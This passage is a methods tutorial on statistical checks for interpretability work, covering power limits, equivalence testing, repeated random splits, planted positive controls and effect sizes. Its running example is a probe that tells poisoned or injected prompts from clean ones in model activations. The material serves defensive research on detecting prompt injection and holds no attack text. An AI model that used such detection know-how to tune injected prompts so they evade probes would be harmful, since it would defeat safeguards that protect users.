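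If a probe works as well on a random network as on the trained one, how much that matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to detect poisoned prompts can use any signal that works on realistic data, though the match suggests that a text classifier that needs less compute might do as well. Showing that the model has learned to recognize injected instructions takes stronger evidence. The analyst could compare the two networks on poisoned prompts and harmless look-alikes with the same length, formatting and vocabulary. Individual words would then be of little help to a probe on the random network, and a clear advantage for the trained one would be hard to explain by surface features alone.

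## What does it mean when a control finds no difference?

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the test was too weak to detect one. Researchers often assume the first. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of these articles based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

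Random halves of a set of clean prompts differ only by chance, even when the prompts vary widely, so a valid test at the 0.05 cut-off will find no difference between them about 95% of the time. An analyst who wants to claim that variation among clean prompts is negligible should instead report its standard deviation and compare that with the gap between clean and poisoned prompts.

A non-significant result is more informative when the two groups could really differ, as with clean prompts on two topics. How much more informative it is depends on the power of the test.

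### The smallest detectable difference

Suppose each group has n prompts and scores have a standard deviation of s. A two-sided test at the 0.05 cut-off has 80% power to detect a difference of about

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

An observed difference is significant if it reaches 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With s = 1, the smallest difference detectable at that rate is 0.40 for 100 prompts per group and 0.56 for 50. A clean-against-clean split of 100 prompts has only 50 per group, so it would miss a difference of 0.4 about half the time. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 prompts per group.

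*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from tool failures, reports this limit for six control comparisons. In one, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the intervention. The paper gives a limit of 17 percentage points for this comparison, so it warns against reading the result as equivalence. That limit may be too high. The usual formula for two independent groups gives about 17 points, but both conditions used the same tasks. The paper's 95% interval, which accounts for the shared tasks, runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points and implies a limit of about 7.5.

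### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin Δ, the size below which a difference would not matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The most common version uses two one-sided tests:

$$t_L = \frac{(\bar{x}-\bar{y}) + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(\bar{x}-\bar{y}) - \Delta}{\text{SE}},$$

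where SE is the standard error of the difference. With large samples and a 0.05 cut-off, the groups are equivalent within the margin if $t_L$ is above 1.645 and $t_U$ is below −1.645. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when an analyst runs both an equivalence test and an ordinary test. With s = 1 and a margin of 0.2, they could look like this:

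| Prompts per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.18 to 0.28 | No | Not established |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 prompts per group, no result could establish equivalence within ±0.2, because the interval extends 0.23 on each side even if the observed difference is zero. Lakens calculates that 80% power requires 429 per group for a margin of 0.2 and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1, if the true difference is zero. With 100 per group, the margin would have to be 0.414 to reach the same power.

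The margin should come from the claim under test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of a drug that weakens muscles, possibly by making them more acidic. If earlier work suggests that this much weakening would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, a researcher could set the margin at 0.1. A change within that margin would be too small to explain the weakness. Similarly, if clean and poisoned prompts differ by 1 standard deviation, an analyst could test whether clean prompts on two topics differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Passing the test would show that this change of topic accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

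When theory doesn't suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) takes a similar approach for whole distributions, with MMD as one of its measures of difference, and acknowledges that the resulting margin needs a more intuitive interpretation. Choosing the margin this way also gives small studies a more lenient test. With ten prompts per group, the margin would be about 1.25 standard deviations, a difference few readers would call negligible. The analyst has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because any two groups count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

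### One split or many

A same-class split can also test the analysis itself, but a single split is a weak check. If a faulty analysis produces a significant difference in 30% of same-class comparisons, one split will miss the fault 70% of the time. With 100 splits, about 30 would be significant, instead of the five expected at a 5% threshold.

The full set of p-values contains more information than the count below 0.05. As in Braun's internal null, the p-values should be roughly uniform if the test is valid and well calibrated, with about 20% below 0.2 and half below 0.5. Technology companies use this to check their A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. They run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes splitting existing user data at random 200 times and computing a p-value for each split.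 For one healthy measure, nine of the 200 p-values were below 0.05. For another measure, all 200 were close to 0.32, which is far from uniform.

A single user with over a million mistakenly duplicated clicks caused the cluster of p-values near 0.32. If one value M dwarfs all the others in a group of size n, the shift in the group's mean and the standard error are both about M/n. Their ratio is therefore always close to 1, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.32. There were no false positives, so counting them would not have exposed the problem. In a typical Microsoft product, 10–15% of measures failed the check that p-values are uniformly distributed.

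Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, used the same idea to test brain imaging software. They ran 1,000 analyses per setting on random groups of healthy people. Standard methods for finding clusters of active voxels gave too many false positives, especially with a lenient threshold for including voxels. In their original study, permutation tests comparing two groups had given the correct rate. They estimate that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies used the most problematic threshold.

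The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common formal check of whether p-values are uniform. It measures the largest gap between the share of p-values below a given value and the share expected if they were uniform. *t-Testing the Waters* (Jeunen, 2025) applied it to 5,000 splits for each of 50 kinds of user event. A gap of about 0.02 is significant at the 0.05 level with 5,000 independent p-values, but the gap has to be about 0.29 with only 20.

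However, repeated splits of the same prompts overlap. If each split divides 200 prompts in half, a group from one split shares about 50 of its 100 prompts with a group from another. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves that p-values from repeated splits of one dataset are exchangeable, which is a weaker property than independence. If one prompt in 1,000 produces an extreme activation, about 18% of pools of 200 prompts would contain at least one such prompt. It would appear in every split of those pools and in no split of the others. Running 5,000 splits therefore measures precisely how the analysis behaves on one pool, but provides little evidence about how it would behave on new prompts.

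The check is even weaker for permutation tests. A random split is a random labelling of the pool, so a correctly coded permutation test gives evenly spread p-values for any pool, apart from ties. The check can therefore reveal coding errors, but not whether the test has power. With one huge outlier among 200 prompts, the p-values would still be evenly spread, but the power to detect a difference in means of 0.4 would fall from 81% to about 44%.

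Repeatedly dividing the real data into training and test sets creates similar overlap. *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls using a single division a "p-value lottery", because another division could give a very different result. The p-values from many divisions are not independent, but twice their average is still a valid p-value, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. If the average is 0.02, the combined p-value is 0.04.

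### A faulty method that raised no false alarms

A test without power can make an invalid method look sound. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* while studying world models, which predict how a system will change in response to actions. Their test checks whether actions affect an outcome, such as whether pulses of light change the activity of cells. It compares how well the model predicts the outcome from the recorded actions and from randomly redrawn ones. The result is an e-value, E, which averages at most 1 if the actions have no effect. The test reports an effect when E is at least 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if there is no effect.

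The redrawn actions must follow the same rule as the real ones. To show why, Xu and colleagues simulated a blob moving on a screen of 256 pixels. The actions had no effect, but the rule for choosing them depended on where the blob had been six steps earlier, and that earlier position also influenced where the blob went next. They then deliberately used the wrong method, redrawing actions by their overall frequency and ignoring the blob's position. This broke the link between position and action, much as an ordinary label shuffle breaks the link between prompt length and class. They expected many false positives, but in every version of the experiment, the test detected no effect in any of the 64 episodes.

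The wrong method was still invalid. The statistic added up prediction scores over all pixels, so one error in the model's response to an action counted many times and could make the recorded actions look far worse than the alternatives. In a related simulation where actions did have an effect, the median log E of the simple sum fell from −17 with 64 pixels to −6,832 with 4,096. The control scaled the sum down when errors were correlated across pixels, but the measured correlations in this simulation were close to zero, so the scaling changed almost nothing.

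Xu and colleagues then tried a statistic that measures how errors combine when the model compares different actions, and scales the sum accordingly. With the same wrong method, it detected an effect in 98.4% to 100% of episodes. With the correct method, it detected none in any of the 64 episodes in each version. This contrast is too large to be due to chance, but they added the analysis after seeing the first result, so they treat it as exploratory and still count the original control as failed.

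A check on a label shuffle could fail in the same way. Suppose an analyst shuffles individual prompts when whole documents should move together, and tests the procedure on data with no effect. If noise from a few extreme coordinates swamps the statistic, the test might show no excess false positives, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the shuffle was valid.

### Planting differences of known size

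A positive control tests whether an analysis can detect a difference that is known to exist. Xu and colleagues' data on light-sensitive cells contained such a difference, because biologists know that light drives the signal they measured. The summed statistic failed to detect it, with a log E of −9,576. Earlier trials on synthetic data had not revealed the problem because they simulated one measurement series per light program, whereas the real data had hundreds of cells sharing each program. A positive control should therefore have the same structure as the real data.

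For activations, the analyst can plant the difference. In a version of the running example with 200 clean prompts, the analyst splits them into random halves, adds the same small vector to every activation in one half, and runs the complete analysis. Repeating this over many splits and several vector lengths shows how often the analysis detects each size. If the coordinates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the results should be roughly:

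| Length of the planted vector | Difference in means along the vector's direction | Distance between means in all 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 6% |
| 1 | Over 99% | 14% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 70% |
| 3 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Both tests have a 5% false positive rate, but the smallest difference they detect with 80% power is about 0.4 for the known direction and about 2.1 for the distance.

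Braun added contamination of varying strength to the simulations of benchmark testing. Power was poor at strengths below 1 on the simulations' scale, about 0.8 at a strength of 1.5, and had reached 1 by a strength of 3. When the surface property used for the baseline was only loosely related to the real source of variation, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, while the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

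Grading the effect matters because detecting a large effect doesn't show that the analysis could detect a small one. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a study of physiological responses that found no effect in individual participants, although its positive controls had worked. The researchers calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. They recommend basing such calculations on the covariance of the actual measurements, because assuming a standard effect size can make the estimate of the required sample size wrong by a factor of ten.

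*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the detection limit in the same sentence as the negative result. For example, "we found no difference and could reliably detect one of 0.4 standard deviations" is much more informative than "the classes did not differ". The limit applies only to the kind of difference the analyst planted to measure it. Adding a constant vector shifts the mean, so a limit measured that way does not show whether the test could detect a change in spread or correlation.

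### Valid tests that see different things

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) shows how much a control's result depends on the statistic, even when the shuffling is correct. Majhi measures how much two classes overlap by drawing a ball around every point and examining the region where balls from both classes intersect. In two dimensions, the Euler characteristic of this region is its number of separate pieces minus its number of holes. The statistic adds up the absolute value of this number as the balls grow.

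Shuffling the labels mixes the classes thoroughly, so a statistic that measures overlap is unusually small when the real classes are separated. Majhi tested all 45 pairs of handwritten digits, using the pixels of the images. Counting shuffles with a value at least as small as the real one gave p ≤ 0.05 for every pair. Counting shuffles with a value at least as large, as permutation tests usually do, gave p ≤ 0.05 for none. Both tests have the correct false positive rate, but an analyst who used only the second would have found no difference between any two digits.

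The statistic can also miss an overlap. A ring-shaped overlap has one piece and one hole, so its Euler characteristic is zero, the same as when the classes do not overlap. For two ring-shaped clouds that met in such a region, the test indicated separation with p = 0.005. Majhi therefore adds a check that finds the radius at which the classes first touch and withholds the verdict if the statistic stays at zero just beyond it. The check was never triggered in 52,650 measurements, so this failure may be rare in practice.

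The units of Majhi's statistic caused a more serious problem. Majhi compared successive checkpoints during the training of image classifiers, using sign flips on paired measurements. Of 12,375 comparisons, 5,633 were significant, and every significant change in the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) suggested that the classes were overlapping more. But the statistic is measured in units of distance, so it changed as the activations spread out. After Majhi divided it by the largest radius considered, 2,707 comparisons were significant, and three quarters of them showed decreasing overlap. The original tests had detected real changes, but mostly in the scale of the activations.

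Checks on data without a difference would not have caught these problems. In 500 trials on such data, the two one-sided tests and the sign-flip test had false positive rates of 4.4% to 6.4% at the 0.05 cut-off, all consistent with 5%.

### Significant but trivial

With a very large sample, the opposite danger is mistaking a trivial difference for an important one. With the 31,134 test examples per class from Abdelnabi and colleagues, an observed difference of 0.02 standard deviations would give p ≈ 0.01 if the examples were independent. If the true difference were also 0.02, the best threshold on that score would classify a single prompt correctly only 50.4% of the time. The 90% interval for the difference would run from 0.007 to 0.033, well inside a margin of 0.2, so the classes would be both significantly different and equivalent for practical purposes.

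The effect size to report beside the p-value depends on the statistic. A direction chosen on separate data calls for Cohen's d, and a probe calls for the AUC or accuracy on held-out prompts. A distance calls for the bias-corrected squared distance, along with the total within-class variance. Reporting the same measure for two clean topics or for harmless look-alikes helps readers judge whether the effect of poisoning is large.

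The real gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps between same-class splits is not an effect size, because that standard deviation shrinks as the groups grow. If the real gap is 1 within-class standard deviation, this ratio is about 7 with 100 prompts per group and about 71 with 10,000, while Cohen's d is 1 in both cases.
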